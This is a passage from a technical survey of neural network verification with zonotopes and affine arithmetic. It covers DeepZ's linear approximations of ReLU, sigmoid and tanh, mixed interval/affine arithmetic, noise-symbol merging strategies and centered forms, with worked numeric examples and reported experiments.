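This is the slope of the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), so the upper edge is the chord itself. The height at this slope is −ul/(u − l). The middle line lies half that distance above the lower edge, and the error is also half the height. DeepZ's form for the output is therefore

λx̂ + μ + μη, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

For example, an input range of [l, u] = [−1, 3] gives λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes the slope as an interpolation between the two stable cases, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(x) = x. Three quarters of this range is positive, so the second case has weight 0.75.

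Singh and colleagues present the rule as the one that minimises the area of the parallelogram. Stolfi and de Figueiredo had stated the same criterion in 2003 for any function of one variable, writing that the Chebyshev line gives the minimum-area parallelogram with vertical sides around the graph. Minimising the area also minimises the error, because the area is (u − l) · 2Δ and the width u − l is fixed. Rump and Kashiwagi's formula for convex functions also gives DeepZ's line, with one change. The formula uses the point where the derivative of f equals the slope of the chord. ReLU has no such point when the neuron is unstable, since its derivative is 0 or 1 and the chord's slope lies strictly between them, so the kink is used instead. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, returns to the general case. It uses the chord slope for any convex or concave activation function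 and lists the touching point for each, which is 0 for ReLU and ln λ for the exponential function at slope λ.

At the best slope, the parallelogram has area −ul. The triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set containing the graph, has half that area. A NIPS reviewer of *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018) asked why the method did not use this triangle, as the earlier verifier PLANET did. A triangle is not centrally symmetric, so no affine form describes it. With the parallelogram, every layer's output is a zonotope, which the next linear layer maps exactly and with little computation.

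Singh and colleagues point out that the rule is also fast, since it takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols and changes only that neuron's affine form. They considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but judged that this would take too much computation. The resulting rule also could not treat neurons one at a time.

A better rule for one neuron does not guarantee better bounds on every example. In AI2's example, the unstable neuron has the range [−2, 2], so DeepZ's rule gives λ = μ = 0.5. The form for ReLU(x₁) then has the range [−1, 2], the same as AI2's. But for the second output minus the first, DeepZ's forms give

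1.5 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.5η,

which can be as low as −0.5. AI2's final zonotope gives a lower bound of 0 and proves the property. AI2 was considerably less precise than DeepZ in Singh and colleagues' experiments, so this example is probably not typical.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the min-range line

DeepZ also covers the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and tanh, two S-shaped activation functions that rise steeply in the middle and flatten towards both ends. Singh and colleagues add a condition here that they do not impose on ReLU. The output form must have exactly the range [f(l), f(u)]. Among the lines that satisfy it, they again take the one with the smallest area, which has the slope

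λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

This is a min-range line. The derivative of an S-shaped function rises to a peak and then falls, so its smallest value on an interval is at one of the endpoints. Rump and Kashiwagi choose the same slope for tanh and similar functions, taking the derivative at the endpoint farther from 0. Their offset, (f(l) + f(u) − λ(l + u))/2, and their error, (f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l))/2, also match DeepZ's.

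Keeping the exact range loses most of the dependence on x when the interval reaches into a flat part of the curve. For tanh on [−1, 2], the line's slope is the derivative at 2, only about 0.07. Its error is 0.757, while the whole output interval, [−0.762, 0.964], has a radius of 0.863. A line with the slope of the chord, about 0.575, has an error of only 0.204, but the range of its form is [−0.779, 1.354], which extends well beyond 1.

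In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) describe a verifier from CEA, which also developed Fluctuat. PyRAT approximates the sigmoid by a line with the same slope as the chord. It finds the points where the curve lies farthest above and below the chord, then places the line midway between the lines through these points parallel to the chord. Rump and Kashiwagi describe the same construction as a Chebyshev approximation, but warn that it may not have the smallest possible error when the range contains both a convex and a concave part of the curve.

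If DeepZ had demanded an exact range for ReLU as well, it would have ended up with intervals. The smallest derivative of an unstable ReLU is 0, so the min-range line is horizontal. A steeper line cannot work. It has to pass on or below the kink at the lower edge of the parallelogram, so at l the lower edge is negative. With slope 0, the output form is

u/2 + (u/2)η,

and it contains none of the noise symbols of x. This is the crude rule from the previous section. Rump and Kashiwagi reach the same conclusion for smooth functions with a minimum or maximum inside the range, for which the ordinary interval is the only min-range choice.

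### The error at a kink

Stolfi and de Figueiredo require the error of a nonlinear step to shrink with the square of the input width, but only for twice-differentiable functions, and ReLU is not twice differentiable at 0.

Take an input range of width w centered on zero, so l = −w/2 and u = w/2. DeepZ's formula gives an error of

(w²/4) / (2w) = w/8.

On the same range, x² runs from 0 to w²/4, its Chebyshev line is horizontal, and the error is w²/8. Halving w therefore quarters the error for x² but only halves it for ReLU. Both errors are 0.125 at w = 1. At w = 0.1 the error is 0.0125 for ReLU and 0.00125 for x², and at w = 0.01 the error for ReLU is 100 times the error for x².

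The Chebyshev line has the smallest error of any line, so the limitation comes from the shape of ReLU itself. A smooth curve looks more like its tangent as we zoom in, but ReLU looks the same at every scale around its kink, since ReLU(tx) = t · ReLU(x) for every positive t.

The error also depends on where the range lies. If a fraction θ of the range is below zero, the error is θ(1 − θ)w/2, which is largest, at w/8, when θ = 1/2. The error falls to 0.045w when a tenth of the range is on one side of zero, and to 0 when the whole range is on one side and the neuron is stable. For x², the error is w²/8 wherever the range lies.

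A network therefore behaves differently from a smooth function as the input box shrinks. Most neurons are not at their kinks for the central input, so each of these becomes stable and its error disappears once the box is small enough. Csendes's MNIST counts show the same effect. At the box sizes used in robustness checks, many neurons are still unstable, and their errors shrink only in proportion to the box.

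### Negative outputs and the interval alongside

DeepZ's form can have a wider range than the plain interval. Its smallest value is λl and its largest is λu + 2μ = u, so the range is

[ul/(u − l), u],

whereas the interval rule gives the exact range, [0, u]. For an input in [−1, 1], DeepZ's range is [−0.5, 1]. Albarghouthi therefore calls the parallelogram and the box incomparable. The parallelogram has the smaller area, but it allows negative outputs and the box does not.

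The impossible values can affect later layers. Suppose h = ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the next neuron computes h + 0.2 as the input to its ReLU. The true range of this input is [0.2, 1.2], so the neuron is stable, and interval arithmetic gives this range exactly. DeepZ's form has the range [−0.3, 1.2], so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and adds another error term.

Affine arithmetic has a similar problem with products, and there is a known fix. Let C = 2 + ε₁, which lies in [1, 3]. The quick product rule gives C · C = 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂, with range [−1, 9]. A program that then computes 1/(C · C) has to stop, because this range contains 0. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 9] for the product and [1/9, 1] for the reciprocal, and both ranges are exact.

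The solution is to keep both an affine form and an interval for each quantity and update them side by side. Wherever the program needs a range, it intersects the interval with the range of the affine form. Rump and Kashiwagi trace the idea to de Figueiredo and Stolfi, who called it mixed IA/AA, for interval and affine arithmetic. They add that Stolfi's own program did not include it. INTLAB does, so its affine results are never worse than ordinary interval results. In the example, INTLAB keeps the interval [1, 9] along with the affine form of C · C, so it can compute the reciprocal.

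The intersection also reduces the line's error, since the line has to fit the function only on the smaller range. If a ReLU's input has the affine range [−1, 1] but the accompanying interval is [−0.5, 1], the smallest possible error falls from 1/4 to 1/6. If the interval shows that the neuron is stable, the error disappears.

PyRAT applies this fix to neural networks. According to Lemesle and colleagues, it runs the box domain alongside the others by default. Boxes are exact for a single ReLU, so PyRAT intersects them with the output of the domains that have to approximate the ReLU.

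The gain depends on where the intervals come from. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that if a zonotope extends beyond a known box, one can construct a zonotope strictly inside the one DeepZ produces that still covers the ReLU outputs of all points lying in both the original zonotope and the box. But they found only "very minor improvements" with boxes from plain interval arithmetic. This is plausible because interval widths grow faster than zonotope widths from layer to layer, so the intervals are rarely tighter deep in a network.

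Boxes from a stronger method were more useful. On an MNIST network with 960 neurons, Jordan and colleagues computed a lower bound of −16.52 after the first phase of their method with zonotopes alone. Adding boxes from an optimisation-based verifier raised this bound to −13.02. The gap narrowed as the method continued, with final bounds of −5.63 without the boxes and −4.47 with them.

### The two-neuron example

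In the two-neuron example, the hidden neurons receive the inputs ε₁ and −ε₁, both with range [−1, 1]. DeepZ's rule gives λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4 for each, so the forms are

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ and h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃.

When the last layer adds them, the terms in ε₁ cancel:

s = 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

The range is [0, 1], which is exact, so DeepZ's forms prove that s stays below 1.5, as intervals could not. The other output is

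d = ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃,

with range [−1.5, 1.5], whereas intervals gave the exact range, [−1, 1]. The same rule thus removes the whole error from one output and makes the other 50 percent too wide.

In the plane of pairs (h₁, h₂), the new zonotope is a hexagon that lies between the lines s = 0 and s = 1, so it excludes the impossible corner (1, 1) of the interval square. But it contains another impossible point, (1, −0.5), where d is 1.5. The hexagon's area is 1.25, compared with 1 for the square. DeepZ minimises area separately for each neuron, in the plane of that neuron's input and output, which does not minimise the area of the joint range of several neurons.

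Other slopes shift the balance between the two outputs. The following bounds use the smallest error that is sound for each slope:

| Slope λ of both lines | Bounds for s (true range [0, 1]) | Bounds for d (true range [−1, 1]) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (min-range, same as intervals) | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| 1/4 | [0, 1.5] | [−1.25, 1.25] |
| 1/2 (DeepZ, Chebyshev) | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 3/4 | [0, 1.5] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
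| 1 | [0, 2] | [−3, 3] |

Slopes above 1/2 are worse for both outputs. Between 0 and 1/2, the upper bound for s is 2(1 − λ) and the upper bound for d is 1 + λ, so raising λ tightens the first bound and loosens the second. No slope is best for every property, and a verifier that chooses its slopes independently of the property will get looser bounds than necessary for some properties.

Keeping an interval alongside each affine form restores the exact range of d. The affine range [−1.5, 1.5] and the interval [−1, 1] intersect in [−1, 1], so mixed arithmetic is exact for both outputs. It is not exact for a further layer that computes s + d, whose true range is [0, 2]. The affine form of this sum is 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, with range [−1, 2], and adding the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 1] also gives [−1, 2]. A tight bound requires combining the cancellation of h₂ in s + d, which the affine forms preserve,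 with the constraint h₁ ≥ 0, which the intervals preserve.

The difference d also occurs in practice. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest of several neuron values, and some tools rewrite it with ReLUs before verification. Lemesle and colleagues describe a published rewriting,

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms are d with b as the input. Their sum always equals b, but if b can have either sign, the zonotope rule adds an error term for each. PyRAT instead uses max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which avoids both error terms and needs one ReLU rather than three.

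### DeepZ's experiments in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. For each image, DeepZ had to prove local robustness with threshold ε.

"Fast and Effective Robustness Certification" compares DeepZ with two other verifiers on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, for ε between 0.005 and 0.03. AI2 was much slower than DeepZ and verified considerably fewer images. DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a linear-bound method from the same year, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. DeepZ's running time rose with ε because a larger box makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol.

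DeepZ's best-known result is on a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, where it verified 97 percent of the images at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On a smaller network with 34,688 units it also verified 97 percent at ε = 0.1, in 5 seconds, but the share fell to 79 percent at ε = 0.2 and 37 percent at ε = 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units it verified 50 percent at ε = 0.006.

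These figures partly reflect how the networks were trained. All of these large networks were trained with DiffAI, which itself uses abstract interpretation to make networks provably robust. One of the NIPS reviewers noted that networks trained for verification are much easier to verify than others. Another asked for attacks on the same images, since a low verified share can mean either that the bounds are loose or that the network is vulnerable. Either could explain the 37 percent at ε = 0.3.

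The reviewers also questioned how new the core idea was, because for ReLU networks the method seemed equivalent or very close to other recent work. Jordan and colleagues later confirmed part of this suspicion by proving that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope at each layer is exactly the box that Kolter and Wong had computed in 2017 with duality. Duality is an optimisation technique that turns a minimisation problem into a search for good lower bounds. DeepZ's remaining advantages were its rules for sigmoid and tanh and the zonotope itself, which keeps the dependence between neurons that a box loses.

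### Later uses of the rule

The ReLU rule has changed little since 2018. ERAN, a verifier maintained by the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, includes DeepZ among its analyses. PyRAT's zonotope domain uses the same slope and error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adds one new generator for each unstable neuron to cover the line's error. Most later improvements add something to the parallelogram or change how the verifier uses it.

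One option is to restore the triangle, as PyRAT's constrained zonotopes do. They keep DeepZ's form for the output y of an unstable neuron and add the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which cut off the lower half of the parallelogram. In the two-neuron example, the inequalities make both outputs and s + d exact, because the description now combines h₁ ≥ 0 with the shared noise symbols.

The inequalities make bounds harder to compute. Bounding an output over an ordinary zonotope takes only a sum of absolute values, but over a constrained zonotope it requires solving a linear program. PyRAT gives each inequality a nonnegative multiplier and improves the multipliers by gradient ascent. Every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. Setting them all to zero gives the ordinary zonotope bound.

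PyRAT also supports hybrid zonotopes, which add noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1, so one description can cover both branches of a ReLU exactly. For a layer with d neurons, Lemesle and colleagues count 4d new continuous symbols, d new binary symbols and 3d constraints. The resulting description of the network is exact, but computing a bound from it requires mixed-integer programming, and the method works only on small networks so far. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) had already combined fast approximations with mixed-integer programming to gain precision.

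ZonoDual, a method by Jordan and colleagues, splits the verification of a deep network into problems about two-layer networks and connects these with multipliers. The multipliers start at values from Kolter and Wong's method, which correspond to DeepZ's slopes. ZonoDual then adjusts them over about a thousand steps to raise the lower bound for the property being verified, so the area criterion no longer determines the result.

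BDD+, an earlier method, uses the same kind of multipliers as ZonoDual but bounds each layer with a box instead of a zonotope. On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.12, BDD+ verified 16.6 percent of the images in 6 seconds each, and ZonoDual verified 52.6 percent in 38 seconds each. The gains were smaller on fully connected networks. With five layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.026, the share rose from 19.8 percent with BDD+ to 28.5 percent with ZonoDual. Part of the improvement may come from the integer programs that ZonoDual can solve for groups of neurons in its last phase, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the zonotopes.

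## Limiting the number of noise symbols

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol for the error of its linear approximation, and the linear layers that follow spread this symbol to nearly every later neuron. A zonotope therefore requires more computation as it moves through a network. Affine arithmetic has the same problem in any long computation. The usual remedy is to merge symbols, which saves time and memory but loses some of the dependence between variables that the symbols record.

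### What a symbol costs

For a layer with p neurons and m noise symbols, multiplying the generator matrix by a p × p weight matrix takes p²m multiplications. With 1,000 neurons and 5,000 symbols, the generator matrix has 5 million coefficients, or about 20 megabytes at four bytes each, and the next linear layer takes 5 billion multiplications. The same layer takes 1 million multiplications for a single input and 2 million for interval bounds. Memory can become the tighter limit in large convolutional networks, where a layer with 30,000 neurons and 10,000 symbols needs 1.2 gigabytes for its generators.

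A fairly ordinary network can reach almost 5,000 noise symbols. An MNIST image starts with one symbol for each of its 784 pixels, and each unstable neuron adds another. If the network has ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and 400 neurons in each layer are unstable, the last hidden layer has 4,784 symbols. A larger perturbation makes more neurons unstable, and with 800 per layer the count rises to 8,784.

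In the worst case, all p neurons in every layer are unstable, so there are about kp symbols after k layers. The next linear layer then needs about kp³ multiplications, and summing over L layers gives roughly L²p³/2. Müller and colleagues accordingly give zonotopes a complexity of O(L²p³), compared with O(Lp²) for boxes. If the verifier keeps the number of symbols near p, the complexity falls to O(Lp³), which is linear in depth.

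### Merging symbols

Removing a symbol loses nothing if its coefficient is zero in every quantity the program still needs. Rump and Kashiwagi call this garbage collection. It rarely helps in a fully connected network, where most symbols have nonzero coefficients in most neurons.

The classical remedy for the remaining symbols is to pick a group of them and give each quantity one fresh symbol instead. The coefficient of the fresh symbol is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients it replaces. Take the forms

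x = 4ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₃ + ε₄ and y = 3ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

Their generators are (4, 3), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Merging ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ gives

x = 4ε₁ + 4η₁ and y = 3ε₁ + 2η₂.

The new forms are sound because 4η₁ can take every value that ε₂ + 2ε₃ + ε₄ can take, and 2η₂ every value of ε₂ − ε₄. The ranges of x and y remain [−8, 8] and [−5, 5]. The loss of precision appears when a later step combines x and y. Before merging, x − y was ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 2ε₄, with range [−5, 5], because ε₂ cancelled. After merging, it is ε₁ + 4η₁ − 2η₂, with range [−7, 7]. Merging all four symbols leaves x = 8η₁ and y = 5η₂, so x − y has the same range as in interval arithmetic, [−13, 13]. The area of the joint range of x and y grows from 80 to 112 with three symbols merged and to 160 with all four merged.

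Merging three symbols in two quantities reduces the total by only one, because two fresh symbols, one per quantity, replace them. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a verifier has to merge more than 1,000 symbols to reduce the total. To go from 5,000 symbols to 2,000, it would keep 1,000 and merge the other 4,000 into 1,000 fresh ones.

### Choosing which symbols to merge

The choice of which symbols to keep has a large effect on the bounds. If the verifier in the example keeps ε₂ and merges the other three, the forms become ε₂ + 7η₁ and ε₂ + 4η₂, and the range of x − y is [−11, 11] instead of [−7, 7].

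An obvious rule is to merge the symbols with small coefficients. Rump and Kashiwagi consider a threshold relative to the largest coefficient, but warn that a small coefficient can be important later. Suppose x and y both have the form 100ε₁ + ε₂, so x − y is exactly 0. The coefficient of ε₂ is only 1 percent of the largest, but if merging replaces ε₂ with a separate new symbol in each of x and y, the range of x − y becomes [−2, 2]. If the next layer multiplies the difference by 50, the range grows to [−100, 100].

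Girard's 2005 method for reachability analysis ranks generators by direction as well as length. Each generator's score is the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them, and the method merges the generators with the lowest scores. The score is zero if the symbol occurs in only one quantity. Such a generator is parallel to an axis, so a box represents it exactly. In the example, the scores are 3 for ε₁, 1 for ε₂, 0 for ε₃ and 1 for ε₄, so the method keeps ε₁.

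Kashiwagi's *An algorithm to reduce the number of dummy variables in affine arithmetic* (2012) also compares each generator with the box around it. "Dummy variables" are noise symbols. If a and b are the largest and second-largest absolute coefficients of a symbol, its score is

ab / (a + b),

and the symbols with the lowest scores are merged first. The formula has a geometric meaning. A single generator spans a line segment, and merging replaces the segment with its bounding box. Measured by the largest coordinate difference, the farthest corner of the box lies 2ab/(a + b) from the segment, which is twice the score. In the example, the scores are 12/7, 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so this rule also keeps ε₁.

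The two rules can disagree in high dimensions. If one symbol has coefficient 1 in each of 1,000 neurons and another has coefficient 100 in just two, Girard's scores are 999 and 100, so his method merges the second symbol first. Kashiwagi's scores are 0.5 and 50, which reverses the order. Girard's score adds up small effects on many neurons, as a later linear layer may also do, whereas Kashiwagi's measures the largest error in any one coordinate.

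Both rules require a symbol's coefficients in all the quantities still in use. Rump and Kashiwagi note that their toolbox INTLAB cannot get this information from MATLAB, so it cannot apply such strategies safely. A network verifier has the information because the current layer's generator matrix contains every quantity that later layers use, except values saved for skip connections.

PyRAT uses this kind of reduction for neural networks. According to Lemesle and colleagues, it can merge noise symbols to keep their number below a set limit, and Kashiwagi's criterion is one way to choose which symbols to merge. Users can tune the reduction for each network. Merging keeps the bounds sound but makes them looser.

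### Keeping the errors in a box

Another way to limit the number of symbols is to keep some errors out of the generator matrix from the start. A hybrid zonotope has the form

c + Gε + diag(b)η,

where b is a vector with one nonnegative radius per neuron and each ηᵢ occurs only in neuron i. The set is a zonotope plus a box. It differs from PyRAT's hybrid zonotopes, which contain symbols restricted to −1 and 1. Müller and colleagues cite 2008 work by Goubault and Putot for this combination, as well as DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). DiffAI computes bounds during training, so it has to repeat the analysis for every batch of images, and the cost of each symbol matters more than in a single verification run.

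The box suits ReLU errors because the error term that DeepZ's rule adds to an unstable neuron occurs in no other neuron of the layer. Storing the term's size in b therefore loses nothing, and the layer needs p extra numbers instead of up to p extra columns.

When the next linear layer mixes the neurons, the verifier can turn the box into ordinary generators, which is exact but adds as many as p columns. It can instead apply the interval rule and compute the new radii as |W|b, which adds no columns but treats the errors in different outputs as independent.

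The two-neuron example shows the difference. With the ReLU errors in the box, the hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ ± 0.25 and h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ ± 0.25.

The interval rule gives s = 0.5 ± 0.5 and d = ε₁ ± 0.5, with the same ranges as DeepZ, [0, 1] and [−1.5, 1.5]. But a further layer that computes s + d gets 0.5 + ε₁ ± 1, with range [−1.5, 2.5]. DeepZ's symbols gave [−1, 2], because the error of h₂ cancelled, and the true range is [0, 2]. Merging ε₁ as well, before the output layer, would lose more precision. The hidden neurons would become 0.25 ± 0.75 each, and s would get the range [−1, 2], which is wider than the [0, 2] from plain intervals.

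INTLAB has a similar box component for rounding errors. Rump and Kashiwagi tested the effect of putting errors there, using the Hénon map, which replaces (x, y) with (1 − ax² + y, bx) at each step. With a = 1.057 and b = 0.3, they started from a box of radius 0.00001 around zero. Ordinary intervals became infinite after 46 steps. With the rounding errors in the box component, affine arithmetic lasted 74 steps. When each rounding error got its own symbol, the radii grew slightly, then shrank, and were still small after 500 steps.

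The errors in this test started at the level of floating-point precision, so the failure came from their later growth. The box component adds up absolute values at every step, and the resulting growth compounds as it does for intervals. For a system of 20 linear equations, however, Rump and Kashiwagi found no difference between the two ways of storing rounding errors. Whether an error can safely lose its symbol depends on how often later steps reuse it.

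### Layers that repeat until they converge

Some neural networks apply the same layer repeatedly until its output stops changing. Müller and colleagues use their tool Craft to verify one such type, the monotone operator deep equilibrium model (monDEQ). Craft applies the solver's steps to a whole set of states. When the new set lies inside an earlier one, it must contain the final state for every input in the box. Craft can then apply more steps to tighten the set.

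An ordinary zonotope suits this procedure poorly because it gains symbols at each of up to 500 steps and because checking whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. Müller and colleagues therefore use a hybrid zonotope, the CH-Zonotope, and regularly reduce its generator matrix to p columns. They put the ReLU errors in a box vector b, which they convert to ordinary generators before the next linear layer. When the generator matrix is square and invertible, the containment check needs only matrix products and sums of absolute values. The check takes O(p³) time and is sound, but it may miss some cases of containment.

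Craft's reduction generalises the classical remedy. It expresses the old generators in a new basis of p directions and adds up the absolute values of their coefficients along each direction. Choosing the coordinate axes gives one fresh symbol per neuron, as before, but other directions can fit much better. For example, take the zonotope with generators (4, 3), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and use the direction of (4, 3) and its perpendicular as the new basis. The new generators have lengths 8.2 and 2.8, and their zonotope has an area of about 92, compared with 160 for the axis-parallel box and 80 for the original. Both reductions leave two symbols, but the range of x − y is [−5.56, 5.56] with the new basis and [−13, 13] with the box. However, the new basis widens the range of y from [−5, 5] to [−7.16, 7.16], whereas the classical remedy preserves the range of each quantity.

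Craft chooses its directions by principal component analysis of the generators, which finds the directions in which they are jointly longest. Müller and colleagues write that older reduction methods were designed for at most about 100 dimensions and generally scale poorly to 500 or more. To save time, Craft recomputes the directions only every 30 steps and reduces the number of symbols every three to five steps.

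Müller and colleagues measured the effect of this reduction by repeating the same steps with an ordinary zonotope, without merging or containment checks. On a network with 40 neurons, Craft was almost five times as fast on average. They found no property that Craft missed but the unreduced bounds would have proved, and for unproved properties the bounds were practically identical. This result may not carry over to other networks. The solver's steps tend to shrink the set, which undoes most of the enlargement from merging, but the layers of an ordinary network need not shrink it.

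Also in 40 dimensions, Craft's containment check was on average 1.8 percent less precise than a nearly lossless method based on linear programming, but more than 10,000 times as fast. The linear programming method took over 500 seconds per check, and Craft may need hundreds of checks for one property.

Another comparison, on 100 MNIST images and a network with 87 neurons, removed parts of the representation:

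| Representation | Images verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Zonotope | 30 | 17.48 |
| Without the box vector | 30 | 23.18 |
| Box only | 0 | 0.38 |

The plain box was 46 times as fast but verified no images. Leaving out the box vector did not reduce the number of verified images here, but it narrowed the range of solver settings for which Craft found a containing set.

Looser sets can even help. Craft deliberately enlarges its sets slightly when merging symbols, because it is hard to show that a very tight set has shrunk further. Without this enlargement, it found a containing set for only 50 of the 100 images and verified 9.

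### Products and softmax in transformers

Transformers create many noise symbols within a single layer, which is a problem for DeepT, the verifier by Bonaert and colleagues. The attention mechanism compares every word of a text with every other word by taking dot products, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

For a text of 20 words, one attention head computes 400 scores. Each score is a sum of products of uncertain quantities, so it adds at least one new symbol for the nonlinear remainder. The textbook formula for softmax then uses 400 exponentials, 20 reciprocals and 400 products, each of which adds another symbol. This makes at least 1,220 new symbols per head, or 4,880 for a layer with four heads, not counting those added when the attention weights are multiplied by the value vectors.

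A stable ReLU adds no noise symbol, but the exponential function is curved everywhere, so its linear approximation has an error unless the input is a single number. Lemesle and colleagues make the same point about the sigmoid, for which PyRAT adds a symbol whatever the input range. Training a transformer to have stable neurons therefore does not remove the symbols added by the exponentials in attention.

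DeepT keeps a fixed number of noise symbols and merges the others into one fresh symbol per variable. It keeps the symbols whose absolute coefficients have the largest sums over all variables. This sum is quick to compute but ignores the direction of each generator. In the example with four generators, ε₂, ε₃ and ε₄ all have a sum of 2, even though ε₃ occurs only in x, so merging it would lose no precision.

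### Why many ReLU verifiers could skip reduction

An ordinary ReLU network with L hidden layers of p neurons can gain at most Lp symbols. By the worst-case estimate above, keeping the number at p would reduce the total work by a factor of about (L + 1)/2. This factor is only 3 for five layers, and stable neurons make the possible saving smaller. In a shallow network, the number of symbols may never rise far enough above p to make merging worthwhile. After 500 repetitions of a layer, the factor would be about 250.

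A feedforward verifier also starts each new image with only the input symbols and does not need to check whether one zonotope contains another. Müller and colleagues note that the common domains for network verification were designed for networks with a small, constant number of layers. Linear bounds with back-substitution have the same O(L²p³) time complexity, so switching to them does not avoid the growth with depth.

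A network with 88,500 hidden units, the size of DeepZ's largest test case, would accumulate tens of thousands of noise symbols if most of its neurons were unstable. The generator matrix of a single wide layer could then take several gigabytes of memory.

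## Mean-value and centered forms, and what kinks do to them

Affine arithmetic tracks dependence through every step of a calculation, and the computation required grows with the number of noise symbols. Centered forms instead evaluate the function at one point of the input interval, then use the derivative or a closely related quantity to bound how far the value can move from there. For a smooth function on a narrow interval, the result is close to the true range. The method works poorly for ReLU because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink.

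### One formula with different factors

Let X be an input interval and c a point in it, usually the midpoint. To get a centered form, we write the function as

f(x) = f(c) + h(x)(x − c)

and find an interval H that contains h(x) for every x in X. The range of f then lies in

f(c) + H · (X − c).

Interval arithmetic still treats the two factors of the product as independent, although both depend on x. But X − c is small when X is narrow, so ignoring this dependence widens the resulting bounds only slightly.

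The mean-value form uses an enclosure F′(X) of the derivative over the whole interval as its factor:

f(c) + F′(X)(X − c).

The mean-value form is sound because the mean value theorem gives f(x) − f(c) = f′(ξ)(x − c) for some ξ between c and x. For example, if f(x) = x(10 − x) on [3, 5] and c = 4, the value at the center is 24 and the derivative 10 − 2x lies in [0, 4]. The form therefore gives 24 + [0, 4] · [−1, 1] = [20, 28].

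The mean-value form covers more than it has to. F′(X) has to contain the derivative at every point of X, but the formula only needs the slopes of lines that start at the center,

(f(x) − f(c)) / (x − c).

For x(10 − x) and c = 4, this slope equals 6 − x, which lies in [1, 3] when x is in [3, 5]. The slope form therefore gives 24 + [1, 3] · [−1, 1] = [21, 27]. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) traces the slope-based centered form to his work with Krawczyk and notes that INTLAB computes slopes automatically.

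A program finds slopes with rules much like those for derivatives. *New slope methods for sharper interval functions* (Oliveira, 1996) lists them. A constant has slope 0, the variable x has slope 1, and slopes add when functions add. The slope of a composition g(f(x)) is the slope of g between f(c) and f(x) times the slope of f between c and x. For products, the slope rule can give a narrower interval than the derivative rule because it takes only one factor over the whole interval and evaluates the other at the center. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], with center 4, the derivative rule gives [5, 7] − [3, 5] = [0, 4], while the slope rule gives 6 − [3, 5] = [1, 3].

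| Method for x(10 − x) | x in [3, 5] | x in [3.9, 4.1] |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [15, 35] | [23.01, 25.01] |
| Mean-value form | [20, 28] | [23.78, 24.22] |
| Slope form | [21, 27] | [23.79, 24.21] |
| Affine arithmetic, quick rule | [21, 27] | [23.79, 24.21] |
| True range | [21, 25] | [23.79, 24.19] |

The slope form and affine arithmetic agree in this small example, but they need not agree in general. As late as 2002, the only numerical comparisons of affine arithmetic that Neumaier knew of were with plain intervals, and he considered it impossible to judge affine arithmetic against slopes.

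With several inputs, the derivative becomes the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. Alefeld (1999), in *Interval arithmetic tools for range approximation and inclusion of zeros*, replaces the mean value theorem with the identity f(x) − f(c) = J · (x − c), where J is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from c to x. An interval matrix that contains the Jacobian everywhere in the box also contains this average.

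### Why the excess shrinks with the square of the width

Suppose X = [c − r, c + r] and all slopes from c lie in H = [p, q]. If p ≥ 0, then f is at least f(c) + pr at the right end of X and at most f(c) − pr at the left end. The true range is therefore at least 2pr wide. The centered form has width 2qr, so its excess is at most 2(q − p)r. The case q ≤ 0 is the same with signs reversed. If H contains zero, the form's total width is 2r times the larger of −p and q. This is also at most 2(q − p)r, so the excess cannot be larger. In every case,

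excess width ≤ (width of H) · (width of X).

Neumaier proves this bound for any number of inputs, where the right side becomes a sum with one product per input.

For a smooth function, both factors shrink together. Moore proved, and Alefeld restates in his 1999 survey, that the width of an interval evaluation goes to zero at least in proportion to the width of its input. Applied to the derivative, this means halving the width of X also halves the bound on the width of H, so the bound on the excess falls to a quarter. On x(10 − x) with input [4 − r, 4 + r], the excess is 4r² for the mean-value form and 2r² for the slope form.

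A small excess can still be large compared with the true range. Alefeld considers x − x² on [1/2 − r, 1/2 + r], where the function has its maximum at the midpoint. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of width 4r. The centered form gives [1/4 − r², 1/4 + r²], which is twice as wide as the true range [1/4 − r², 1/4], however small r is. Away from such stationary points, the true width shrinks only in proportion to r, so the relative error tends to zero as r does.

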